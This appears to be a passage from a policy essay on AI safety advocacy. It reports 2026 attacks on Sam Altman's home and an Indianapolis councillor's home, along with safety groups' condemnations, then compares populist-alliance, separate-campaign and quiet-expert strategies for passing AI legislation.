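Early on 10 April 2026, an attacker threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco and set fire to a gate. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, outside OpenAI's headquarters, which he had allegedly threatened to burn down. In May he pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and attempted arson, and he also faces federal charges, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty*.

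The evidence about his motives is incomplete:

- Court documents describe his writing about AI's risk to humanity and "our impending extinction", as reported in Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026).
- He reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord server over about two years.
- In an online essay, he called AI executives psychopaths and wrote that they were "almost nothing like you", according to jasmi.news.
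- His public defender said he was having a mental health crisis and that prosecutors had overcharged him, according to PBS's *Attorney says suspect in attack on OpenAI CEO's home was in midst* (2026).

Moreno-Gama's writing combined the safety movement's central fear with populist contempt for the elite. That does not establish what led to the attack, and many people have read the same arguments without hurting anyone. Within 48 hours, police had arrested two other people over shots fired at Altman's home, then released them while the investigation continued. They reportedly had no connection to Moreno-Gama, and their motive is unknown.

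That same month, someone fired 13 shots at the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis city councillor, while he and his eight-year-old son were inside. Neither was injured. The attacker left a note that read "No Data Centers". Days earlier, officials had approved a data centre in Gibson's district with his support, according to WRTV's *Indy councilor's home hit with 13 shots in targeted attack*. Police called the shooting "an isolated, targeted incident" and had not identified a suspect when CBS News reported it. The note makes the grievance fairly clear, but it doesn't show whether the attacker belonged to any group or cared about AI beyond the data centre.

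After the firebombing, PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment." Most prominent safety advocates, including some of Altman's harshest critics, also condemned the attacks on him. But many strangers on Instagram were delighted, and one asked where to contribute to the suspect's bail.

Safety groups had dealt with violent language before, and it can come from their own hires as well as from populist partners. The Center for AI Safety, which wanted to reach ordinary people, parted ways with John Sherman about two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced of him saying that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to "burn down" the laboratories. Sherman said he regretted the wording and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut AI down.

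Jasmi.news argues that violence is a foreseeable result of inflammatory warnings about AI, though it does not blame safety writing for these attacks. Transformer replies that decades of climate activism have not led to the violence one might expect, and that organised politics gives angry people something better to do. There have been too few incidents to tell which view is right. Safety groups should still expect opponents to link them to the next attack, whoever commits it. They can limit the damage by controlling their own language, but that becomes harder as they appear at more events with allies. After the London march, where some people chanted "Techbros, back in the basement!", PauseAI UK's members argued at length about whether to use the word "techbro" at all.

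### Three strategies

Safety groups can join a broad populist alliance, run separate campaigns that cooperate on single votes, or work quietly with legislators from both parties. Here is what each requires:

| Strategy | What it requires | Best result so far | Likely way to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad populist alliance | Partners who will reject a deal that leaves out catastrophic risk; funding that populists will tolerate | Joint declarations and rallies, but no law | Partners accept a deal on jobs or electricity and go home |
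| Separate campaigns | A proposal that several groups already want to pass or defeat; separate names, messages and money | Defeat of the moratorium on state AI laws in 2025 | No suitable vote comes up, or the allies disperse after it |
| Quiet expert work | Access to officials; experts whom both parties consider independent; a leader willing to sign | California's SB 53 | The industry lobbies harder and weakens the text |

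Separate campaigns are the least demanding arrangement, because allies like those who defeated the moratorium need not trust each other. Leicht notes that PauseAI's part in that fight was tiny beside Steve Bannon's, which made it harder for opponents to dismiss the public anger as the work of safety groups. He would like to see more groups with a narrow focus, such as Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against child sexual abuse material. Each could speak for people it really represents, and one group's mistake would do less harm to the others.

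The drawback is that the industry and its allies decided there would be a vote on the moratorium. Safety groups that want to pass legislation would have to create the occasion for an alliance themselves, for example by supporting a union's bill on reporting layoffs in return for the union's support on testing. Such a trade has definite terms, unlike a joint manifesto, and either side can withdraw if the other doesn't deliver.

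Quiet expert work has produced the most legal text, and from January the new committee chairs in Congress will need people who can draft legislation. But this work requires trust from both parties, and Republicans have become suspicious of anyone with safety funding. A group also can't work quietly with a Republican office while denouncing the oligarchs with Sanders. Different organisations could divide these jobs, but only if they are separate in funding as well as in name.

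The broad alliance could achieve the most, because no other strategy is likely to produce enough pressure for a ban or a compulsory licence. But it depends on populists being willing to reject a bill that protects workers if it does nothing about catastrophic risk, and nobody has yet seen them do so. If Sanders or Casar did, Hashim's worry would look much weaker. Until then, safety groups have good reason to work with populists on individual votes and to keep their name, funding and demands separate.
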